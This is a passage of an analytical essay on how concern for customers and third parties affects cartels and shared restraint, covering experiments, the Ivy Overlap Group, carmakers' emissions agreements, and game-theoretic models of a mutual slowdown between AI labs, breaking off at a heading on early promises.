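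The American effect is statistically clear but small. Hwang and Bowles show how such reluctance could still reduce cooperation. In their model, people resent members who contribute less than half of what they could, and punish them if this resentment outweighs their altruism toward them. Suppose each unit contributed benefits every member by 0.3, and the strength of resentment is also 0.3. With no altruism, members contribute 0.5, just enough to avoid punishment. As altruism rises to 0.12, punishment becomes less of a threat and contributions fall to 0.3, which is what selfish people would give without punishment. Contributions then rise again because members place more value on the benefit to others, but contributions don't return to 0.5 until altruism reaches about 0.67.

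This model assumes that people punish out of anger rather than calculation, and Hwang and Bowles have some evidence for that. In one experiment they cite, 60 per cent of cooperators paid to punish defectors they would never meet again, even though punishing cost them as much as it cost the defector. In a cartel, by contrast, firms usually punish by returning to competition, which benefits customers, so concern for customers can make them more willing to punish. None of these experiments separates concern for customers from self-interest.

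### Students and small sums

The sums in these experiments are small. Cooperating once in the Boston game cost about 7 US cents, and a defection in Norway sent the student organisation about 33 euro cents. The bystanders in Amsterdam could lose at most €7. With so little money at stake, people can afford to act on a mild concern for others, but they might not do so if it meant losing a market. On the other hand, they might care more about a serious harm than about a loss of €7.

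Gomez Martinez and colleagues note that experiments with professionals often give similar results to those with students, and that other research links managers' values to how responsibly their firms behave. But the students were spending their own earnings, whereas a manager also answers to owners and employees. The harm was also certain and known in advance, so the students could not persuade themselves it might not happen. Nor had they spent years building a product in the belief that customers would be better off with more of it. In the models, that kind of concern for customers weakens an agreement most.

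Distance from the victims may matter too. In the second Amsterdam experiment, with 96 students, the experimenters bought €7 of carbon offsets after a fair sale or no sale and none after an unfair sale, so an unfair sale harmed no one in the room. The students showed less concern in the earlier test than those in the first experiment, and 35 per cent of the goods sold were fair, compared with about 65 per cent in the first. The two experiments drew on different groups of students, so distance may not explain the whole gap. If distance explains much of the gap, experiments with a victim in the room overstate how far people will restrain themselves to prevent a harm spread thinly over millions of strangers.

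## Cartels and shared restraint in real markets

Real firms have far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and some have kept to agreements for decades, but their motives are much harder to observe. In the models, firms with a real concern for their customers find it harder to hold back together, so such firms should appear less often in cartels. No one can observe a firm's consumer weight θ directly, so the evidence is indirect: the social responsibility scores of known cartel members, a long agreement among universities with declared social aims, and two cases of carmakers accused of holding back cleaner technology.

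### The responsibility scores of cartel members

Ferrés and Marcet (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Corporate Misconduct*, followed 80 US-listed firms that took part in 56 international price-fixing cartels between 1998 and 2012. They used ratings from the financial data company MSCI to compare each firm's social responsibility score from 1998 to 2016 with the scores of similar firms in the same industry. The score is a firm's recorded strengths minus its recorded "concerns", adjusted to make the years comparable.

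Joining a cartel had no statistically significant effect on firms' scores, which followed the same path as their peers' while the cartel lasted. The scores rose only afterwards, once the public knew of an official investigation, and the increase outlasted the fine. Strengths (good works) rose by about three-quarters of the sample average, but concerns (marks against the firm) did not fall. The largest member of each cartel improved most, firms short of cash did little, and those that acted early in the investigation received lower fines. These patterns suggest that the firms were repairing their reputations.

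Over the whole period, the cartel firms had a higher average score than their peers (0.023 against 0.009), but this is weak evidence that responsible firms collude more. Scores were about 0.027 higher after the breakup, and 302 of the 665 yearly observations of cartel firms come from that time. That rise alone would produce roughly 0.012 of the 0.014 gap.

We can infer little about θ from these results. Ferrés and Marcet left out governance and MSCI's product category, the latter because cartels can also collude on quality. Their score covers community relations, the environment, employees and diversity, so a firm could do well on all four without caring how much its customers pay. The score also counts concern for the environment, which can make an agreement easier to keep in the models. A firm with a θ of zero may still pay for good works if they bring in business or make a regulator more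 lenient.

The comparison also can't show whether responsible firms are more likely to stay out of cartels, because every firm in the cartel group had joined one. Some of the peers may have been colluding too. Ferrés and Marcet cite an estimate that authorities detect only 10 to 30 per cent of cartels.

### The Overlap Group

Universities are a more interesting case because they have no shareholders and declare a social purpose. For more than thirty years, the eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met to agree on how much the families of students receiving financial aid should pay. They called themselves the Ivy Overlap Group, after the applicants whom more than one of them had admitted. MIT News' *Vest Hopes for Fresh Look at Antitrust Aid Case* dates the practice from 1958 to 1990, when an antitrust investigation stopped the annual meetings. The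 Harvard Crimson's *Leading Separate Lives* puts the end in 1991, when the Ivy League formally gave it up. Either way, the practice lasted far longer than the five or six years that Ferrés and Marcet cite as the average for an international cartel.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Decision and Order* (1992) describes the agreement's three parts. The universities gave aid only to students who needed it, which ruled out scholarships for academic or athletic talent. They used a common formula to calculate what a family could afford. They also agreed on how much each applicant admitted to more than one of them would contribute. According to their manual, the purpose was to "neutralize the effect of financial aid" so that students would choose a university on other grounds.

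MIT defended the arrangement as a way to spread limited money fairly. If the universities bid against each other for the strongest applicants, some of the money would go to students who could afford to attend anyway, leaving less for those who couldn't. The government considered the arrangement a price cartel. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1991) argued that some students had lost aid they would otherwise have received and that their families had paid more as a result. The common formula was stricter than the federal one. For example, it counted both parents' income after a divorce and did not let parents deduct certain business losses.

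#### How the members policed it

Each spring, financial aid officers met for two days with lists of the applicants they had in common, showing what each university planned to charge the family and how large a grant it planned to offer. For applicants with three or more offers, someone called out each name and the universities compared figures. They ignored differences of less than $500. For larger differences, they agreed on a common figure or settled on one near the middle, and they expected each other to use it. The universities sent out their offers shortly after the meeting, so a member that planned to undercut the others would have revealed it in advance. The members kept comparing late awards and appeals until each student had chosen a university.

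A university could still compete outside the formula. In October 1986, Princeton began to offer $1,000 research grants to highly qualified students, regardless of financial need. The other members saw these as, in effect, merit scholarships and complained until Princeton withdrew them. The court found that cheating was rare and that all the members knew it could bring severe sanctions. But the enforcement the court describes consisted of complaints, not a return to open competition.

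According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Trial Brief* (1992), the group tried to recruit Stanford in 1986 because members were losing too many shared applicants to Stanford's more generous offers. Stanford refused because it thought the arrangement might be illegal price-fixing, and the group continued without it.

#### Does its long life contradict the models?

At first sight it does. In the linear model, nine firms selling identical products have nothing to gain from holding back once θ exceeds one-ninth, or about 0.11. Universities that valued their students' welfare even modestly should have had no reason to keep meeting. (The figure is only a rough guide, since universities ration their places and do not sell identical degrees.)

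The schools may have cared less about students than they claimed, and the court found some support for this. Aid officers spent no more than a few minutes on each disputed case, and the court concluded that the agreed figures owed more to "compromise and expediency" than to a genuine effort to assess need. According to the government's trial brief, the members also told each other their planned tuition, and MIT used the information when setting its own.

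The other answer is that the universities cared about particular students. If competition moves grants from poor applicants to talented ones who could pay, it harms the people a university most wants to help, so concern for them favours restraint, as concern about pollution does in the models. Events after the meetings stopped give this view some support. Tuition at the former members grew at about the same rate as at comparable colleges, which suggests the meetings had not been keeping it high, but grants became slightly less concentrated on poorer families. Still, the universities may have had mixed motives all along.

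The agreement's stability doesn't settle the question, because members that cared only about profit could have kept to it too. In the linear model, nine such firms can sustain an agreement if their discount factor is at least 0.74. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the discount factor is 0.91 even if cheating goes unanswered for a full year, and a low offer usually came to light much sooner, at the spring meeting.

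#### How it ended

The government ended the agreement. After a two-year investigation, the Justice Department sued all nine universities on 22 May 1991. The eight Ivy League members accepted a settlement that barred them for ten years from agreeing on financial aid, without admitting they had broken the law. Only MIT contested the suit, as The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Breaking the Trust* (1992) recounts, and it lost in the district court in September 1992.

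A year later, in *United States v. Brown University*, a federal appeals court overturned that decision. Two of the three judges agreed that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, covered financial aid. But they held that the lower court had not properly considered MIT's social and competitive justifications, and they sent the case back. MIT and the government settled on 22 December 1993, so no court decided whether the benefits to poor students justified the restraint. The settlement allowed universities to share some information about aid.

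A 1994 law let universities discuss aid formulas if they admitted students without considering their ability to pay. Seventeen universities belonged to a group formed under the law, the 568 Presidents Group, according to Inside Higher Ed. In 2022, lawyers for about 200,000 students sued, alleging that the members had acted as a cartel and had favoured wealthy applicants. Twelve have settled or agreed to settle, for a total of roughly $320 million, according to WHYY's *2 more universities to pay $35.2M to settle allegations*. The other five, including MIT, are still contesting the suit. An appeals court has let them challenge the ruling that allows the students to sue as a group, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell, Four Other Universities May Appeal Class Certification* (2026), and the trial is on hold. If the students are right, some members had the law's protection without keeping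 the commitment to ignore applicants' ability to pay.

### US carmakers and smog

The Overlap Group limited discounts. There is less evidence about rivals that hold back a technology, and the best-known American case is less conclusive than is commonly thought.

Early in 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported the main charge, that the companies had been "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since as early as 1953. They allegedly agreed to a one-year delay in introducing devices to control "blow-by", the gases that leak past an engine's pistons. They also allegedly introduced exhaust controls only after outside firms had developed their own.

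The carmakers had a legitimate reason to meet, since the federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution. In 1955 they had signed a cross-licensing agreement, which let each company use the others' patents. Such an agreement can spread a good invention quickly, but it also reduces the reward for inventing, because rivals can copy the result at once. A firm that expects to gain little by moving first has little reason to break a shared delay.

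The government's evidence came from a grand jury that spent 18 months collecting documents and testimony but never issued an indictment. The civil case ended in a consent decree (a settlement that a court approves and can enforce) in October 1969. The companies refused to admit liability, as recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The decree barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

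Private plaintiffs then sued for damages, but those in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* did not try to prove any specific delay. If the government was right, the restraint lasted up to 16 years. However, neither the settlement nor the private suits established how long the restraint delayed clean-air equipment.

### German carmakers and diesel exhaust

The German case is better established because the companies admitted taking part. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car use more of the fluid or go further between refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. They also shared their assumptions about average fluid use. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021) dates this conduct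 from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014.

The companies agreed not to compete on doing better than emissions law required, although they had the technology to do so, but they did not agree to break the law. The Commission did not object to several other forms of cooperation among the same engineers, including a standard filler neck for the tank and shared software for dosing the fluid, because it saw no sign that they made the cleaning less effective. It also dropped a separate allegation about particle filters for petrol cars for lack of evidence, according to the law firm Ashurst.

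Daimler exposed the cartel to the Commission and in return escaped a fine of €727 million, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers* explains, while BMW and Volkswagen paid €875 million between them. The standard models leave out this kind of betrayal, since a deviating firm in them gains by taking its rivals' customers rather than by informing on them. By the official dates, though, the conduct had ended about three years before inspectors arrived in 2017, so Daimler's report did not bring the cartel down.

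Self-interest can explain why the agreement held for so long. Rivals could inspect one another's tanks as soon as a new car went on sale, so nobody could cheat in secret for long. Responding might take years of redesign, but in the linear model, with three firms that care only about profit and an interest rate of 10 per cent, an agreement can last even if retaliation takes nearly six years. The gain from cheating was probably also small. Someone who buys a cleaner car gets only a tiny share of the cleaner air, so the first carmaker to fit a bigger tank might have won few extra customers.

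Both car cases are consistent with the models but are weak tests of them. Slower progress on exhaust cleaning harmed people who breathe the air, so a carmaker that cared strongly about them would have had an extra reason to stop holding back. As far as the German decision shows, none did so openly. The companies may have given the public little weight, or each may have feared that a regulator would make cleaner equipment compulsory once one firm had proved it practical.

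Even sincere concern might not have been enough. In *Corporate Social Responsibility by Joint Agreement*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Schinkel and Treuren summarise a model in which firms invest in responsible production and then compete for customers who value it. If the firms set their level of responsibility together, they choose a *lower* one than they would separately, because each no longer has to spend money to keep up with the others. This holds even when firms also care about responsibility for its own sake. In the same model, an agreement to limit output instead raises the profit on each customer, so firms spend more on responsibility to attract them. The model covers the terms firms would choose, not whether they would cheat. Still, it fits the German case well, where companies that stopped competing on cleanliness settled for what the law required.

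### Agreements that never came to light

All these cases became public through an investigation or a lawsuit, which biases the sample in ways that are hard to correct. A tacit agreement that works well may leave no documents and no informant. The sample probably also omits agreements that collapsed after a few months, the kind the models predict for firms that care about their customers. It may therefore make restraint look more durable than it is.

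Refusals to join are even rarer in the records. Stanford's is the clearest one here, and the reason it gave was the law, not student welfare. Stated reasons are weak evidence anyway, because a sincere organisation and one with something to hide would have told outsiders much the same thing. MIT explained its social aims in full when it defended itself in court, and the American carmakers had official encouragement for their joint work on pollution.

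To separate the two, researchers would need to compare similar rivals that differ in how much they care about the public, in markets where all agreements come to light, including those that failed. Nobody can make that comparison yet, because there are only a handful of known cases among nonprofits. The record also has no case of rivals who believed their product would do its users a great deal of good and still agreed to hold it back, which is the case most relevant to the models.

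## Applying the models to a slowdown between AI labs

There is no such case on record, so the models apply to AI labs only by analogy. In this analogy, output is the pace at which a lab develops and releases more capable AI systems. Consumer surplus is the benefit users get from having better AI earlier, and pollution is the expected harm from unsafe AI. A mutual slowdown corresponds to a cartel's cut in output.

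AI labs resemble the firms in these models in the main respect, since each lab gains by advancing while its rival holds back and loses when its rival advances. But firms in a cartel profit directly from restraint, because customers pay them higher prices. In a slowdown, users lose the benefits of earlier AI and nobody else receives those benefits, so the labs have to gain in some other way, such as by spending less on computing or by lowering the risk of a disaster that would hurt them too. Capability also accumulates from one period to the next, unlike a firm's output.

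### Earlier benefits and lost benefits

Consumer surplus in the models corresponds to the benefit of having AI *sooner*, which is easy to confuse with the benefit of having it at all. A lab that expects AI to cure diseases can still expect those cures if the technology arrives later, but a catastrophe could prevent them permanently.

Suppose AI will bring people a benefit of $b$ every year. Racing for a year makes the benefits start a year earlier, but adds a probability $p$ of a disaster that destroys them permanently. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the whole stream of benefits is worth $20b$, so racing brings a gain of $b$ and an average loss of $20pb$. A lab that cared only about these benefits would prefer to go slower if $p$ were above 5 per cent, however large $b$ was.

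A strong belief in AI's benefits therefore increases both what a lab expects to lose by waiting and what it expects to lose if AI goes wrong, so whether the belief makes the lab want to hurry depends on the risk. One objection is that people who die during a delay will never see the cures, which is a reason to discount later benefits more heavily. At a discount factor of 0.9, the break-even risk is 10 per cent.

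### A slowdown game

The numbers in this illustrative game are invented. In each period, two labs choose whether to hold back or race. Each lab's private payoff is 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each racing lab also adds $s$ to both labs' payoffs, where $s$ is the benefit minus the harm of its racing, as the labs count it. $s$ is positive if the labs give more weight to the benefit than to the harm, and negative if they give it less.

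| Payoff to a lab | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The lab restrains | 3 | $s$ |
| The lab races | $5+s$ | $1+2s$ |

If the labs punish a deviation by racing for ever, the formula for the critical discount factor gives

$$\delta^* = \frac{(5+s)-3}{(5+s)-(1+2s)} = \frac{2+s}{4-s}.$$

| $s$ | Gain from racing once | Loss in every later period | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
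| −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 |

At $s = 1$, each lab's payoff is 3 whether the labs race together or restrain themselves together, so labs with an $s$ of 1 or more no longer gain from mutual restraint. At $s = -2$ or less, a lab gains nothing by racing alone, so a slowdown holds without retaliation.

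The threshold rises steeply, as it did for firms held to a fixed output, because the labs can only race or restrain. The severity effect again raises it more than the temptation effect does. As $s$ goes from 0 to 0.5, the gain from deviating grows by a quarter, while the loss from punishment halves.

The labs could agree to something milder by taking turns, so that one races while the other restrains. The lab that has to wait is the one with a reason to cheat, and it will keep waiting if

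$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{1+s}{4-s}.$$

At $s = 0.5$ this is 0.43, compared with 0.71 for full restraint, and the labs average 3 per period either way. When $s$ is above 0.5, they would prefer taking turns. Labs that value AI's benefits can therefore keep to half a slowdown when they couldn't keep to a full one, as long as the lab that waits can count on getting its turn.

### Labs too fearful to race back

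When $s$ is between −2 and −1, the labs are still tempted to deviate but no longer want to retaliate. At $s = -1.5$, a lab gets 3.5 by racing alone, more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. But if its rival races, it gets −1.5 by holding back and −2 by racing back. A threat to race back is therefore not credible, because racing back would add to a danger that the lab fears more than falling behind. This is an extreme form of the willingness effect.

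A different threat could still sustain restraint. If one lab deviates, the other races from then on while the deviator restrains. The threat is credible because neither lab can do better given what the other is doing. At $s = -1.5$, the deviator gains 0.5 once and then gets −1.5 instead of 3 in every later period. The critical discount factor is $(2+s)/5$, which is only 0.1 in this case.

The opposite arrangement, in which the deviator keeps racing and the other lab holds back, is also an equilibrium, and it lets the deviator gain permanently. A lab that has just gained a head start is unlikely to be the one that backs down, especially if its rival is known to fear a disaster. The labs might also fail to settle who yields. In the equilibrium where each races at random, each lab races half the time at $s = -1.5$ and gets an average payoff of 0.75 per period. The threat of ending up there is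 enough to sustain restraint if the discount factor is at least 0.18.

Game theorists call this an anti-coordination game because each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that trust reduces the incentive to cooperate in such games. A lab has the most to gain from racing when it is sure its rival will hold back.

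### A race that may end

A threat to race next period works only if racing will still matter then. Suppose the labs give next period's payoff a weight of 0.95, but the contest has a 0.3 chance of ending each period. The effective discount factor is then $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. This is above the threshold of 0.5 at $s = 0$ but below the threshold of 0.71 at $s = 0.5$. The labs can sustain restraint only if $s$ is below about 0.4.

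Labs with an $s$ of −1 could keep holding back together with up to a 79 per cent chance per period that the race ends. That limit falls to 47 per cent for labs with an $s$ of 0 and 25 per cent for labs with an $s$ of 0.5. Askell and colleagues make the same point when they write that responsible development may be closer to a one-shot game than to a repeated one if AI progress is very rapid.

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) also find that the length of the race matters. Teams in their model imitate whichever behaviour earns more, without looking ahead. Safe teams give up some earnings in every round. Unsafe teams keep those earnings and move faster, but risk losing everything they have earned. A third group plays safe at first and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. The safe teams and the copiers do well in long races, but the copiers make little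 difference in short races, where the final prize is far larger than the rewards along the way.

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, they take over a short race unless the risk of disaster is above 78 per cent. When the risk is below 33 per cent, the teams as a group are better off developing unsafely, because a team that finishes in two-thirds of the time earns 1.5 times as much per round, which makes up for up to a one-in-three chance of losing everything. The teams face a dilemma only between 33 and 78 per cent, where they would all do better by playing safe but end up developing unsafely. Below 33 per cent, they resemble labs with an $s$ of 1 or more, though Han and colleagues reach that result by counting the teams' own earnings and not their users' benefits.

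A short race also leaves little time to recover from trusting the wrong rival. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will either hold back until someone races or race whatever happens. With the effective discount factor of 0.665 and $s = 0$, it is worth holding back at first if the lab thinks there is at least a 34 per cent chance that its rival is the first type. This threshold rises to 73 per cent at $s = 0.3$, where an agreement is still possible, and falls to 10 per cent at $s = -0.5$.

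Trust plays a similar part in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two profit-seeking firms that advance at a fixed speed and decide when to stop for good, knowing that further progress could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. In the setting used to study trust, each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes, and this happens in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, they might either stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever.

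### Leads that last

Like the cartel models, the slowdown game leaves out the possibility that a lab gains a lasting or decisive lead. Suppose that the race ends with the same 0.3 chance per period and that the winner then gets a prize. A lab that is racing alone when the race ends wins for certain; otherwise, the labs have equal chances of winning. Even at $s = 0$, restraint fails once the prize is worth more than about 13, a little over what a lab gets from four periods of mutual restraint. A smaller prize would be enough if the advantage from racing alone lasted for several periods.

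People also react to falling behind, even when no one has cheated. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a repeated race in which progress accumulated. A safe choice cost 1 and moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice cost nothing and moved the player 1.5 steps. Each round had a prize of 4, and the whole race had a prize of 100. After the fifth round, the game had a 0.2 chance of ending each round. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe development. In a slowdown, this would make an accidental gap between labs almost as dangerous as a deliberate breach.

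Lasting leads don't rule out restraint, though, if the danger is great enough. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed $g$, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

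In the simplest version, the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant $\lambda$ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The result then depends on two cutoffs:

| Risk of disaster | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$ | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

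Here pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety research. The lower cutoff is the growth in profit that both firms give up by pacing, so below it they would rather both race than both pace. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between the two cutoffs, a grim trigger can sustain pacing.

The model has no separate condition on the speed of retaliation because each firm sees the other's progress immediately and can respond at once. A firm that deviates cannot profit unnoticed, so the firms can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find cases in which both firms do better by taking turns to develop than by pacing together, similar to the turn-taking in the slowdown game.

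### Hidden progress

Labs can't see each other's progress immediately, because a lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it. When Fudenberg and Koh add such a delay to their model, a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. The firms can still sustain pacing however long the delay is if the risk of disaster is high enough, and they can't pace at all if it is low enough. In the middle range of risk, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

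The slowdown game gives a rough idea of how quickly labs must respond to a deviation to sustain restraint. If a deviation goes unanswered for $k$ periods, restraint requires $\delta^k \geq (2+s)/(4-s)$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no end to the race, labs with an $s$ of 0 must respond within 13 periods, and labs with an $s$ of 0.5 within six. If the race also has a 0.3 chance of ending each period, labs with an $s$ of 0 must respond within one period, and labs with an $s$ of −1 within three.

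Restraint can be as hard to see as cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns of its rival's decision to stop after a random delay. The firm that stops first loses ground, and the danger continues, until its rival learns of the decision and stops too. If news travels slowly enough, the firms may never stop, even though both would have stopped if they could see each other's decisions immediately. Faster news doesn't always help, because each firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, then restore it as transparency increases further.

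Knowing how capable a rival is can also do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race in which teams trade safety for speed and the first to finish wins. If two teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and recklessness counts as much as skill towards winning, the paper's formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67 per cent when both teams know both. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut corners.

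These findings concern different kinds of information. To sustain a slowdown, labs need to know whether their rivals are keeping to it, and they might be able to prove this to each other without revealing who is ahead.

### More labs, and rivals abroad

With $n$ labs, each of which adds $s$ by racing, the critical discount factor in the slowdown game becomes

$$\delta^* = \frac{2+s}{4-(n-1)s},$$

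if the private payoffs stay the same. At $s = 0.3$ it rises from 0.62 for two labs to 0.74 for four, and four labs stop wanting mutual restraint at $s = 0.5$ instead of 1. At $s = -0.5$ it falls from 0.33 to 0.27. More labs therefore strengthen whatever effect $s$ already has, because a breakdown sets more of them racing. The private incentives usually get worse too, as they do in a cartel.

Two models from 2026 focus on those private incentives. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but moving faster raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses top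 human experts in every field. They would take 69 months under a binding rule that maximised their joint payoff.

In this scenario, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (a measure of the total risk of catastrophe) by at least 0.083. Labs under a common rule accept it for a cut of 0.0025. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. The cut that racing labs require is 0.050 when there are two labs and 0.106 when there are four. If one of three labs slows to the common-rule pace alone, the other two slow down only partly, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three slow to that pace, it falls to 6 per cent.

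Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slower would not hold. But the labs in this model choose their pace only once, so they cannot respond to a rival that breaks the pledge. This is the one-period problem that the theory of tacit collusion starts from, so it doesn't show whether the threat of retaliation could sustain a pledge. The numbers also depend on an assumed 75 per cent risk of catastrophe at full speed. At 25 per cent, a racing lab would accept a month of delay for a cut of only 0.017.

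*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) These firms would gain from an agreement, but most of the model's remedies come from outside, such as mergers, regulation of resources and devices that commit firms to caution. According to a summary from UChicago Harris, a government project designed to put safety first could also encourage private competitors to be more cautious. Its aim would be the opposite of that of the public firm in Mota's model, which wants to produce more.

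A rival that never joins the agreement is a harder problem. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead. In the slowdown game, suppose that an outsider's progress lowers each member's payoff by $x$ in every period of restraint, but has no effect on a member that races. The critical discount factor becomes $(2+s+x)/(4-s)$. At $s = 0$ and an effective discount factor of 0.665, restraint fails once $x$ exceeds 0.66, or about a fifth of the value of mutual restraint. If the outsider is likely to cause a disaster anyway, a member's own racing adds less to the danger, so $s$ rises too.

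Whether countries face the same incentives as firms is disputed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, from the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China. In the model, economic growth is highest when both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other, and repeating the game makes the rivalry worse.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that countries overestimate what they would gain by racing, and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race too. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that racing is not always a country's best choice and that self-interest alone can support a moratorium under certain conditions. In the slowdown game, both papers are claiming that the payoff from racing alone is below 5, or that $s$ is low enough to remove the temptation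 to race.

### Labs that disagree about the danger

So far both labs have had the same $s$, but they may disagree even about whether it is positive. If one lab has an $s$ of 0.5 and the other an $s$ of −1, their critical discount factors are 0.71 and 0.20, and whether the agreement survives depends on the more optimistic lab.

When the labs disagree more, at $s = -1.5$, the pessimistic lab would rather let the optimist race than race back, so a grim trigger would not deter the optimist. A limited punishment might still work. The pessimist could race for three periods after a deviation and then return to restraint, restarting the three periods if either lab fails to take part. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no chance of the race ending, this would deter the optimist, and the pessimist would be willing to carry it out because refusing would only prolong the punishment. If the race has a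 0.3 chance of ending each period, no amount of racing back would deter the optimist.

A lab may also believe that its own racing is safer than its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for racing on this ground, when an actor thinks its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own. Suppose each lab counts $s_o$ for its own racing and $s_r$ for its rival's. The critical discount factor is then

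$$\delta^* = \frac{2+s_o}{4-s_r}.$$

With $s_o = 0.5$ and $s_r = -1$, this is 0.5, the same as for labs that care only about their private interests. The lab is more tempted to race because it trusts itself, but it would also lose more if the slowdown broke down and its rival started racing.

The belief is much more damaging to a slowdown if one lab can win the race. A lab that could shut its rival out by getting far enough ahead would no longer have to fear the rival's response, and it would count the harm it thought it had prevented as a benefit of winning. If both labs thought this way, each would believe it served the public by breaking the slowdown, but would see the same move by its rival as a threat.

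### What race models assume about motives

Most formal models of AI races leave out the benefit to users. Askell and colleagues do so deliberately, treating companies as if profit were their only motive. They find this implausible, but they expect other motives to favour responsible development and to "rarely push against it", which would make the profit-only case close to a worst case. That assumption is reasonable for testing a product before release, which protects users. It is less safe for a long delay to a product that already seems good enough, because concern for users can then favour going ahead. In the slowdown game, labs with a positive $s$ are worse partners than labs that care only about themselves.

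Armstrong and colleagues include a motive beyond profit, which they call enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity toward the rival. They consider a case with $n$ teams in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and taking risks can help a team win as much as skill can. Each team then chooses a safety level of $1/(en)$, up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent at an enmity of 1 and 60 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. With two teams, the same reduction in enmity eliminates the risk.

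In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that wants people to have AI and doesn't mind who provides it has low enmity, so it takes fewer risks. A positive $s$ has the opposite effect in the slowdown game. The results differ because *Racing to the Precipice* treats delay as harmless. A lab is a better partner in a slowdown if it mainly wants AI to arrive safely and a worse one if it mainly wants AI to arrive soon, and the same lab may well want both.

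The models from 2026 are closer to the game in this section, but they leave out labs' concern for the benefits of progress to society. Gan excludes consumer surplus from the labs' payoffs and acknowledges that including it would change the standard for judging their pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they took account of a disaster's cost to society, which agrees with the models of concern for third parties.

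Their formula suggests that firms would find it harder to hold back together if they valued the benefits their rivals bring to users. Such a firm would mind its rival's progress less, which in effect lowers $\beta$. In the example with $\alpha = 2$ and $g = 0.5$, the minimum risk at which the firms can sustain pacing rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.5. At a risk of 0.6, two firms that cared only about profit could hold back together, while two that also valued each other's contribution to the public could not.

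## What AI labs have promised and done about slowing down

AI labs have made promises about slowing down since 2018, and in 2026 two of them said they had delayed training new models. A promise's effect on a mutual slowdown depends on whether it is conditional on what rivals do. If a lab will hold back whatever happens, its rivals can race without making it speed up. A promise to hold back only if the others do gives them a reason to join, but it changes nothing until they have.

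### Early promises

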